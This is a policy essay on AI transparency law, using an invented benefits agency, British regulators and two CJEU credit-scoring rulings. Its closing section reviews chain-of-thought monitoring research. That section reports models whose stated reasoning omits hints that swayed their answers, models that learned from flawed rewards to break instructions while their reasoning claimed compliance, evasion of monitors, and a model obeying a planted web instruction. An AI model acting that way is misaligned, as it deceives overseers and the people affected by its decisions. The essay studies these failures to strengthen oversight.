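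Suppose a regulator could replace a general duty to explain suspended benefits with a detailed rule on what the notice must contain, and that the rule costs €300,000 more to write but saves €25 of staff and legal time per case. If the rule fitted every case, it would save the invented agency €100,000 a year on its 4,000 proposals and recover the extra cost in three years. If it fitted 5% of cases badly, at a cost of €200 each, the average saving would fall to €15 per case and recovering the cost would take five years. If it fitted 12.5% of cases badly, it would save nothing. A transplant service that makes 40 decisions a year would need 300 years to recover the cost even if the rule fitted every case.

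Whether a detailed rule is worth writing depends on its total savings across all the institutions that would use it. Ten agencies like this one would recover the cost in six months, even counting the 5% of cases the rule fits badly. Detailed rules are therefore better suited to loan refusals, benefit suspensions and CV screening, which organisations carry out in huge numbers and in similar ways. Standards are better for rare decisions, and for new uses of AI agents where nobody yet knows what a typical case looks like. Technical change also weakens the case for detailed rules. If new technology forced the regulator to rewrite the notice rule every three years, a single agency that needed five years to recover the cost would never do so.

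Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what a law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate transparency", but a café owner who uses software to choose among job applicants probably can't, and may guess or ignore the duty. Small organisations may therefore need specific rules more than large ones do, although people often defend vague principles as less of a burden on small businesses.

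Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. A rule can be very simple, such as "Send a notice 14 days before stopping a payment." It is easy to write, and every agency knows in advance what to do. A baseline could combine a few simple rules like this with broader standards, and leave detailed rules to the sectors that make enough similar decisions to justify them.

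### Transparency under three British regulators

In Britain, regulators interpret the transparency principle for their own sectors. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has no separate transparency rule for AI. In its AI update of April 2024, it pointed to existing duties, including a requirement that firms give retail customers the information they need to make timely and informed decisions. For a bank that uses AI to price loans, transparency therefore mostly means that the customer understands the product and can choose sensibly.

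The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Device law requires manufacturers to supply the information people need to use a product safely, such as its intended purpose. In June 2024 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. These principles also cover a device's performance and known limitations. Much of this information is for the doctor, and the patient may never see it. A doctor needs to know, for example, if the manufacturer tested a skin cancer tool mainly on pale skin.

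Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces many of the relevant duties through the Online Safety Act. Platforms must explain in their terms of service any technology they use to detect illegal content proactively, including when they use it and how it works. Ofcom can also require the largest services to publish transparency reports. These duties give users general information and let outsiders compare platforms, but a user can't learn from the terms of service why software removed a particular post.

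All three duties suit their sectors. A bank customer has little use for a device manufacturer's test results, and a radiologist doesn't need a platform's annual report. But none of these duties alone guarantees that people will be told the main reasons for an AI decision about them, so that guarantee has to come from a law that applies across sectors.

Britain already has part of a single AI law that applies across sectors. Its data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it. If the benefits agency were in Britain, claimants would have these safeguards when the AI agent stopped payments by itself. They would not have them if a caseworker meaningfully reviewed each proposal, even if the caseworker still relied mostly on the AI system's reasons.

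### Whether sector regulators are enough

The first argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is their expertise. Someone who has spent years supervising hospitals can tell errors that kill patients from minor ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single AI regulator could lack such knowledge and treat very different industries alike. They add that a new act would take time to draft, so it could not help with immediate risks.

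Sector regulators also have powers they can use now. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, the competition and consumer authority reminded businesses that consumer law fully applies to such products. The Society for Computers & Law reports that Meta amended its terms to make them fairer. The data protection regulator told the parliamentary committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. Supporters of relying on existing regulators can also point to the EU, which spent years writing one law and then had to postpone its most important duties.

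These are good reasons to keep sector regulators, but they do not show that sector regulators are enough. A regulator's expertise in hospitals does not help a worker whose employer has no comparable regulator, and consumer law does not protect a benefits claimant, who is not the agency's customer. A regulator whose powers begin when a hospital or bank uses a system can do little about a fault that the developer built in. The Muse case shows that existing law can work well when a regulator with a clear remit notices a problem. The committee was mostly concerned with cases where no regulator has a clear remit or the regulator does not notice the problem.

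Several regulators could also share enforcement of a cross-sector law. Parliament could enact a short list of baseline duties, have the financial and medical regulators enforce them in their own sectors, and make a central body responsible for developers and for sectors that nobody else covers. The medical regulator would still decide what counts as an adequate explanation of a diagnosis, but not whether patients are owed one. Without clear rules for cases that two regulators could claim, this arrangement would reproduce the confusion it was meant to fix.

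It would also need money. In February 2026, regulators told the same committee that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's harms and asked for more funding and closer cooperation, Computer Weekly reported. A law that gave 13 regulators new duties without new staff would probably produce more guidance but few inspections.

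## Deciding whether to require transparency of process or of outcomes

A law that promises transparency about AI decisions has to specify what institutions must disclose and to whom. For example, a benefits agency could publish its screening rules, tell a claimant why it stopped her payments, confirm that it has stopped them, or release figures on how often its suspensions are wrong. All of these count as transparency, but a claimant preparing an appeal needs different information from a regulator looking for discrimination.

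### Four things an institution can disclose

Process transparency covers both the procedure applied to every case and the reasons for the decision in a single case. Outcome transparency covers both the result in a single case and the pattern of results across many.

| What the institution discloses | Kind | Who can use it | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Process | Regulators, auditors, campaign groups | Whether staff follow it, and how often it leads to errors |
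| Reasons in one case | Process | The person affected and her adviser | How the institution treats other people |
| Result in one case | Outcome | The person affected, who learns that there is something to challenge | Why the institution decided as it did |
| Pattern across cases | Outcome | Regulators, legislators, researchers | Why any one person got her result |

Official guidance sometimes uses these words differently. *Explaining decisions made with AI* is joint guidance for British organisations from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, separates process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and running its system. An outcome-based explanation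 clarifies a particular decision, including the reasoning behind it. The guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in British data law.

The ICO therefore distinguishes between explaining the system as a whole and explaining a single decision. It classes the reasons for suspending one claimant as an outcome-based explanation, whereas the baseline counts them as process transparency. Tests that compare how different groups fare are outcome transparency under the baseline, but the ICO lists their results mainly among process-based explanations. A law that used the phrase "outcome-based explanation" to expose unequal error rates would therefore probably improve letters to claimants without disclosing any error rates.

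The guidance works well as a checklist for those letters. The ICO suggests that organisations consider explaining their reasons, who is responsible, what data they used, how they ensured fairness, how well the system performs and what the decision will mean for the person. Not every explanation needs all six. The ICO also expects an explanation when a person makes the final decision with help from an AI system, so the benefits agency would still be expected to explain the system's part in a suspension that a caseworker had signed.

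The political scientist Jane Mansbridge drew a third distinction, between transparency in process and transparency in rationale. By transparency in process she meant opening deliberations and negotiations to public view. She preferred transparency in rationale, which she defined as transparency "in procedures, information, reasons, and the facts on which the reasons are based" (quoted in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). Her definition covers both the general procedure and the reasons in a particular case, and leaves only the discussion private. Courts work roughly this way, since judges deliberate in private and then publish a reasoned judgment.

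Mansbridge's preference fits officials better than it fits AI systems. Her *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* contrasts representatives whom voters keep in line through monitoring and sanctions with those whom voters choose because they already share the voters' aims. The second kind can mostly account for themselves by explaining their reasons. An agency that buys a screening system has no comparable reason to trust the system's aims. It might reasonably let caseworkers discuss a difficult file in private, but it has much less reason to keep the system's records from an auditor.

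### Unequal errors at the benefits agency

One in ten of the agency's 4,000 proposed suspensions is wrong. Suppose an auditor sorts them by whether the claimant belongs to group A or group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed suspensions | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 210 | 190 | 400 |
| Share of proposals that are wrong | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| Loss if all wrong suspensions stood | €315,000 | €285,000 | €600,000 |
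| Average loss per proposal | €105 | €285 | €150 |

Group B receives a quarter of the proposals but would bear nearly half of the losses. Readers could not learn this from even a faultless process document. Suppose the system flags claimants whose reported income changes sharply from month to month, and people in group B more often work irregular shifts. The agency applies the same rule to everybody, and it could truthfully publish the signal, the source of the income data, the overall error rate from its tests and the instructions to caseworkers. Readers might guess that the system makes more errors with irregular workers, but they would not know that the error rate in group B is almost three times as high.

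The error table has the opposite weakness, because it gives an individual claimant no ground for an appeal. A claimant in group B can learn from it that 19% of suspensions like hers are wrong, but not whether hers is one of them. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the agency suspended her over a payment of €1,900 in May. She might then recognise the payment as three months of back pay and send the payslips.

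Producing a reliable table is hard because somebody has to find out which proposals were wrong. The easiest method is to count successful appeals, but this can hide differences between groups. If half of the wrongly suspended people in group A appealed successfully and only a fifth of those in group B did, the agency would count 105 errors in A (3.5%) and 38 in B (3.8%), which are almost the same rate. A baseline should therefore require institutions to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

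The sample need not be large if the gap is wide. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two error rates at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

files from each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 7% and 19%, that is about 120 files per group. For 7% and 10%, it is about 1,350, which is more than group B's proposals in a whole year.

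The comparison also depends on the denominator, which in the table is the number of proposals. If group B accounted for 47,500 of the 100,000 files that the system screens, then 0.4% of files in each group would lead to a wrong proposal, and the agency could claim to treat the groups equally. Both calculations would be correct. Errors per proposal measure how far a caseworker can trust a proposal about someone in group B, while errors per file measure how likely a claimant is to be wrongly flagged. If the law does not specify which figure to publish, an institution can choose the more flattering one, so it is safer to require both.

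### Whether openness makes decisions more acceptable

Governments often hope that openness will make people more willing to accept decisions. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) gives several reasons why it might. People who can watch officials at work have less reason to suspect them. They may find the officials' arguments convincing, or at least come to respect the other side. Many people also value a fair procedure for its own sake, even when the decision goes against them. But a sceptic can dismiss an official's reasons as empty talk, and openness may reveal behaviour that lowers people's respect for the institution.

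Experiments suggest that giving reasons for a decision does more for its acceptance than giving full access to the process. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept how a decision affecting their everyday lives had been made if they could see the reasoning behind it. Careful reasons given afterwards could considerably improve acceptance of a decision made behind closed doors. Full openness did better only when it showed decision-makers arguing respectfully and rationally.

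De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues also used vignettes, short invented scenarios, about representatives making decisions in schools. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, they report that transparency made people more accepting of the procedure in some circumstances, but they call the idea of a straightforward positive relationship naive.

The subject of the decision may also matter. De Fine Licht's *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) argues that transparency is less effective when a decision trades off human life or well-being against something else. She tested the role of the policy area with 1,032 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. If she is right, a hospital that explains how it rations intensive care should expect to gain less goodwill than a council that explains its parking rules.

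This evidence favours requiring reasons over requiring open meetings, but it comes from overlapping groups of researchers and concerns human decision-makers. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) extend the argument to AI in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* and consider explanations key to perceived legitimacy. Studies would need to test separately whether people respond to reasons from an AI system as they do to reasons from a school's representatives.

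More importantly, these studies measure whether people accept a decision, and people can accept a wrong decision that harms them. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that decision-makers can gain legitimacy merely by appearing open. Suppose half of the 400 wrongly suspended claimants would normally appeal and win, and a warmly worded letter reduced that to 40%. Another 40 wrong suspensions would stand, costing claimants €60,000 a year, while the agency's satisfaction scores might well improve. An agency should therefore test whether wrongly suspended people can use its letters to find the mistake.

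### Judging staff by their methods or their results

An institution also has to choose between process and outcomes when it holds people to account. It can judge a caseworker by how she reached her decisions (process accountability) or by how they turned out (outcome accountability). Which of these it can do depends largely on what it discloses or records.

The economist Andrea Prat analysed a similar choice in a theoretical model, which de Fine Licht and Naurin summarise. An agent in this model is anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an official or a fund manager. Prat argued that people generally benefit from seeing the consequences of their agent's actions. Seeing the actions themselves can backfire, because agents who know they are being watched may do what looks conventional instead of what they believe is best. A caseworker whose manager checks only whether she completed every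 box on a form might likewise stop asking unusual questions that would expose errors.

Outcomes are a poor guide to a caseworker's performance when she handles few cases. Suppose 80 caseworkers each receive 50 of the agency's proposals at random. The average caseworker would receive five wrong ones, but by chance alone about nine caseworkers would receive two or fewer and about ten would receive eight or more. If the agency ranked its staff by how many wrong suspensions they let through, it would partly be ranking their luck. Across all 4,000 cases this luck mostly averages out, so error rates are better for judging the system and the agency than for judging one caseworker.

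Outcome targets can also distort behaviour. An agency that has to reduce wrong suspensions could stop proposing suspensions in difficult cases, including many where they are justified. The regulator would need to see the number of proposals and an estimate of missed cases alongside the errors.

Process disclosure has a different weakness, which is that the institution usually controls what it releases. De Fine Licht and Naurin call this agent-controlled transparency and warn that it invites window dressing. After television cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, ministers began holding much longer private lunches beforehand, which led the European commissioner Margot Wallström to joke that "we are gaining weight". Sweden has had strong public access to official documents since the eighteenth century, but officials there traditionally settle things orally. When a Swedish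 commission investigated the country's Cold War cooperation with NATO, it had to go to London for some of the most important papers.

A benefits agency could respond to a disclosure law in the same way, by publishing a flawless procedure while giving staff an unwritten instruction to approve whatever the system proposes. Information from outsiders is harder for an agency to fake. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which press freedom was more effective against corruption than transparency rules that officials implemented themselves. Similarly, an auditor who draws her own sample of files is harder to mislead than one who reads the agency's description of how it handles them.

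### What EU courts require for automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has interpreted this restriction in two cases about credit scores.

In the first case, the CJEU (2023) considered SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added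 that its business partners made the actual decisions.

That defence would have left OQ with nobody to ask for the information. SCHUFA said it had made no decision, and the lender, which had made one, generally would not have the information SCHUFA held. The court prevented this by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was poor.

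The GDPR forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid basis for SCHUFA's scores. The CJEU also said that an authorising law must allow people to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision, and must require the organisation to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

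The GDPR's restriction, like Britain's safeguards, would clearly apply if the benefits agency's AI agent stopped payments by itself. This is less certain if caseworkers approved its proposals. SCHUFA's score went to a separate company, so the ruling does not settle what happens when one organisation both produces and uses a score. But the judges worried that organisations would evade the law by calling a decisive score mere preparation, and a caseworker who approves practically everything would raise the same worry.

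In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by a credit company, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, but it disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, even though the information it had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK had won in the Austrian court.

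The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and the complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The benefits agency could write, for example, "We would not have proposed a suspension if your income in May had been below €1,400."

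The words "actually applied" make this standard stricter than it first appears. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK one thing and based her rejection on another, it has to explain the difference. A plausible account of how the system usually works would not be enough. Systems built on language models raise a further problem, because the reasoning text they produce may not accurately describe how they reached a decision.

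The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

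Together, the two rulings give people a strong right to know the reasons for a decision in their own case, but no comparable right to know the pattern across cases. CK could learn how the company reached her score without ever finding out whether it misjudges women, or people in her district, more often than others. A wronged claimant cannot simply request error rates by group, even though the duty to prevent discriminatory effects suggests that organisations should measure them. An organisation can hardly prevent discrimination if it does not check for it.

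AI agents make the reasons for a decision harder to reconstruct because they choose some of their steps as they go. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts the rejection emails. Such an agent would fall under both the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the AI Act's high-risk duties. The paper advises companies to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Without a record of what the agent did in a particular case, an employer could describe only what the agent was supposed to do, which would fall short of the court's standard.

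### What disclosure costs

Gaming is the most familiar risk of disclosing how a system works, but the risk depends on what the institution discloses. If the benefits agency publishes a legal condition, such as a maximum income, people can respond only by meeting it or by lying about it, and the agency can check for lies. Publishing an indirect signal, such as frequent changes of bank account, is riskier because a dishonest claimant can avoid the signal while remaining ineligible. Individual letters reveal less than a full list of signals, though people on an online forum could piece together much of the list from a few hundred letters. Error rates by group would barely help a fraudster, so fear of gaming is a poor reason to withhold them.

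Transparency of outcomes poses a greater risk to privacy than transparency of process. A letter to a claimant about her own income mostly discloses what she already knows. But to publish error rates by ethnicity or disability, an agency must hold that data about people, and a table for a small town could identify someone if a row contains only one wrongly suspended person. Auditors can reduce these risks by collecting sensitive data only for the audit sample and merging small groups before publication.

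Explanations can also reveal information about third parties, for instance when a claimant asks why her neighbour kept his payments. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the ICO thinks this may not be a problem if organisations assess the risk beforehand and make "justified and documented choices" about how much detail to give.

Commercial secrecy mainly affects the general procedure and its weights. The CJEU's solution protects companies against unnecessary disclosure, but it depends on someone pursuing the case, and few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract. Public bodies can avoid much of the problem when they buy a system. If the benefits agency's contract requires the supplier to give the main reasons for each proposal and open its records to auditors, the agency will not have to answer for decisions it cannot explain, as SCHUFA's lenders did.

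None of these drawbacks justifies withholding everything. UNESCO says any limit on rights should have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. By that standard, an agency could leave one fraud signal out of a letter, but it could not withhold the whole letter to protect that signal.

### When to require each kind

A baseline should require every institution that uses AI to make or help make decisions about people to disclose its general procedure. A page or two in plain language is enough for the public, and the regulator should have access to the full documentation. This takes little work because the institution writes it once, and outsiders need it to know what to investigate. For a system with little effect on anyone, such as a spam filter, it may be the only disclosure worth requiring.

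The duty to tell people the result and the main reasons should apply whenever a decision significantly affects them, including when staff make the final decision but usually follow the system's proposal. Otherwise, an institution could avoid giving reasons by having an employee sign off on the system's proposals. The reasons should identify the data that determined the result and, where possible, what would have changed it.

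The regulator should require an institution to report error rates by group if it makes enough similar decisions to measure those rates and a reviewer can establish which decisions were wrong. The benefits agency easily meets both conditions. A transplant service that makes 40 decisions a year would need six years to collect 120 cases in each of two equal groups, so it should send its results to a national body that can combine them with those of other hospitals. When nobody can tell for decades whether a decision was right, as with some choices about children in care, the regulator has to rely on the procedure and the reasons given for the decision, and should inspect both more closely.

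An institution that withholds any of this information should have to tell the people affected that it has done so and on what grounds, and give the withheld information to a regulator or court that can overrule its decision.

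## Judging whether an AI system's stated reasoning can be relied on

The EU's highest court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied to a person's data. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can omit something that changed the decision. Institutions may still want to use it as the required explanation because it is easy to read and produce, so a baseline must specify how much weight to give it.

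### How models come to write out their reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write a long passage of text, called stated reasoning or a chain of thought, before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual design of language models limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence without writing anything down. On hard problems that take more steps, the model has to write out intermediate results and build on them, much as a person uses scratch paper for long division.

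On easier problems, a model may write out reasoning it doesn't need. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less robust in such cases, and many official decisions are probably this easy. For example, a model hardly needs written reasoning to compare a claimant's income with a limit, so the reasoning it writes may have little to do with its answer.

Regulators still have good reasons to want an AI system's stated reasoning. When an AI agent stops a payment, the payment records show that it did so but not why, and the stated reasoning may be the only record of a reason. It can also expose misconduct. Korbak and colleagues quote a model's reasoning, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An investigator who found that sentence would know to check the website for a planted instruction.

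The text that reaches the investigator may differ from what the model wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's internal computation, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary might omit that the model first found a claimant eligible and then reversed itself.

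### Faithfulness and monitorability

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable if a person or another AI system can use it to predict or detect the model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of long multiplication to explain why OpenAI concentrates on monitorability. A model might skip the step 2 × 2 = 4 in its text. The text would then be an incomplete account of the computation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 could still follow it.

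Reasoning can be monitorable even when it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the benefits agency's system suspends payments because of frequent changes of bank account but always cites irregular income in its reasoning, and the two nearly always occur together. An auditor could predict suspensions quite accurately from the stated reasoning. But a claimant who relied on it would send in her payslips and lose her appeal, because nobody had told her about the bank accounts. Monitorability may therefore be enough for a supervisor looking for problems, but a person contesting a decision needs the real reason.

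A monitor may also fail to use relevant information well even when it has it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three AI models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Across 59 cases, its grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. All three models accepted one analysis that rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the code measured text.

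In their other experiment, the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model received a hint attributed to an authority. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed, so nobody could confirm that the reasoning was faithful. A simple rule that looked only at the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning text had helped. An agency that claims to supervise an AI system by reading its reasoning should also have to compare that method with a simpler check.

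### How often reasoning mentions a known influence

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the input that could sway the model's answer, then checking whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged answers in a recognisable pattern or attributed one to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

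In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

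Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Newer models can clearly do better than the 2025 figures, but a regulator cannot assume that a particular one does.

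A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If that gap carries over to official decisions, the benefits agency's system could mention an influence in its reasoning but omit it from the letter it drafts for a claimant.

These percentages also depend on the classification method. Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. If a law required reasoning to be "80% faithful", developers would have an incentive to choose the method that gave them the highest score. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from a benefits file, in which dozens of facts may influence the result at once.

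Suppose caseworkers' old notes in the agency's files, such as "probably works cash in hand", tip the system towards suspension in 200 of its 4,000 proposals. If the system's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 25% of those cases, 150 claimants would face a proposal that left it out. If the rate were 89.9%, about 20 would. The agency would have to test its own system to find out which figure was closer.

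### What OpenAI's measurements found

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task while another, the monitor, answers questions about what the first model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes three kinds of test. The first adds something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. The second uses problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

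In its simplest form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72. One that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear no innocent cases.

In these tests, monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better than those that see only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning generally helps. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes this mostly to shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. The gap in monitorability narrows when Astra's reasoning is longer.

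In one test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Longer reasoning did not solve this problem. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. The planted-hint experiments found the opposite pattern, in which the reasoning acknowledged the hints more often than the answers did, so an auditor should read both.

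OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, the company had earlier treated a low success rate as a good sign. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also produce reasoning that merely suits its reader. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

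OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a decline. It released Astra anyway, because in other tests Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it does not specify the limit in the system card.

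### How training can damage the record

The most direct danger is rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks. If a grader penalises any mention of cheating, the model can earn a better grade either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues warn that even rewarding shorter or more polite reasoning might make it less faithful. Grading only the final answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both.

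Training a model with a flawed reward for its answers may be enough to make its reasoning uninformative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks, sometimes with a reward that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times too much, while their reasoning mostly discussed staying within the limit. Across the tasks, models trained with the flawed reward broke the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with the right reward. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations.

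The researchers designed these rewards to conflict with the task, so 18% is not an estimate for products on the market. But such a conflict could easily arise by accident. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier rewarded its system whenever a caseworker approved a proposal. The system might learn to propose suspensions that tired caseworkers approve without careful review, while mentioning only the eligibility rules in its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model infer from training examples what the reward actually favoured, then added its description to the trained model's instructions. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

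*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that training a model to use less reasoning does not always make its stated reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. Developers therefore need to measure the effect of each training method instead of assuming it.

New designs could also remove the need for written reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which can repeat part of their internal computation before producing the next piece of text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It has found a link between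 that control and the model's growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but is still investigating the cause.

Developers protect the reliability of stated reasoning mainly by not showing it to graders during training. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on reasoning and will report monitorability results for its new frontier reasoning models while it relies on monitoring their reasoning. This precaution can fail. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models, but argued that this had not damaged monitorability. The nonprofit Redwood Research mostly agreed with that argument in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. An outside review like this gives a regulator more evidence than a developer's assurance, although Redwood was reviewing OpenAI's own account.

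Regulators could also make the recorded reasoning less reliable. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show reasoning to users, because fear of lawsuits and embarrassment could lead companies to train the reasoning to look safe. Requiring a minimum score for monitorability carries a similar risk. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores how readable and complete reasoning is, but advises against using the scores as a training target, since a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

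### Checking the reasoning against other evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Influences that nobody thought to look for | May omit or misstate the real cause |
| Action log | What the system did, when and with which tools | Often does not show why |
| Internal states of the model | Information the model holds or uses but does not write down | Requires access to the model and specialist methods |
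| Input-change test | Whether a particular fact changes the decision | Covers only the facts that the tester chooses |

Action logs are the most dependable record of what happened, if the agent cannot edit them. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough that a monitor can flag them without seeing the agent's reasoning. Subtler problems are harder to judge from actions alone, because an honest mistake can look the same as deliberately poor work.

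Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal states. Li and colleagues could tell from these states whether a model's reasoning contained a given step, but software that read only the text did about as well. When they suppressed the internal signal for "this code has a vulnerability", the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11 cases. This is some evidence that the signal influenced the verdict, but it would be a poor basis for deciding one claimant's appeal. The benefits agency might also lack access to these states if it rents the model from a supplier.

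Input-change tests are more practical. The tester changes one fact in a file, leaves everything else alone and runs the system again. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that the system would not have proposed a suspension if her May income had been below €1,400. The agency can enter €1,399 and see whether the proposal disappears. Answers can vary between runs even when the input stays the same, so the tester has to run both versions several times. Guan and colleagues run each version 30 times. They also found that chance variation had produced a false decline in one of OpenAI's earlier measurements, and now use some runs to select cases and others to measure the effect.

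The same idea can test the reasoning itself. A reader sees the system's answer and reasoning in one case, then predicts its answer in a slightly altered case. If the reasoning is informative, the reader should predict better with it than without it.

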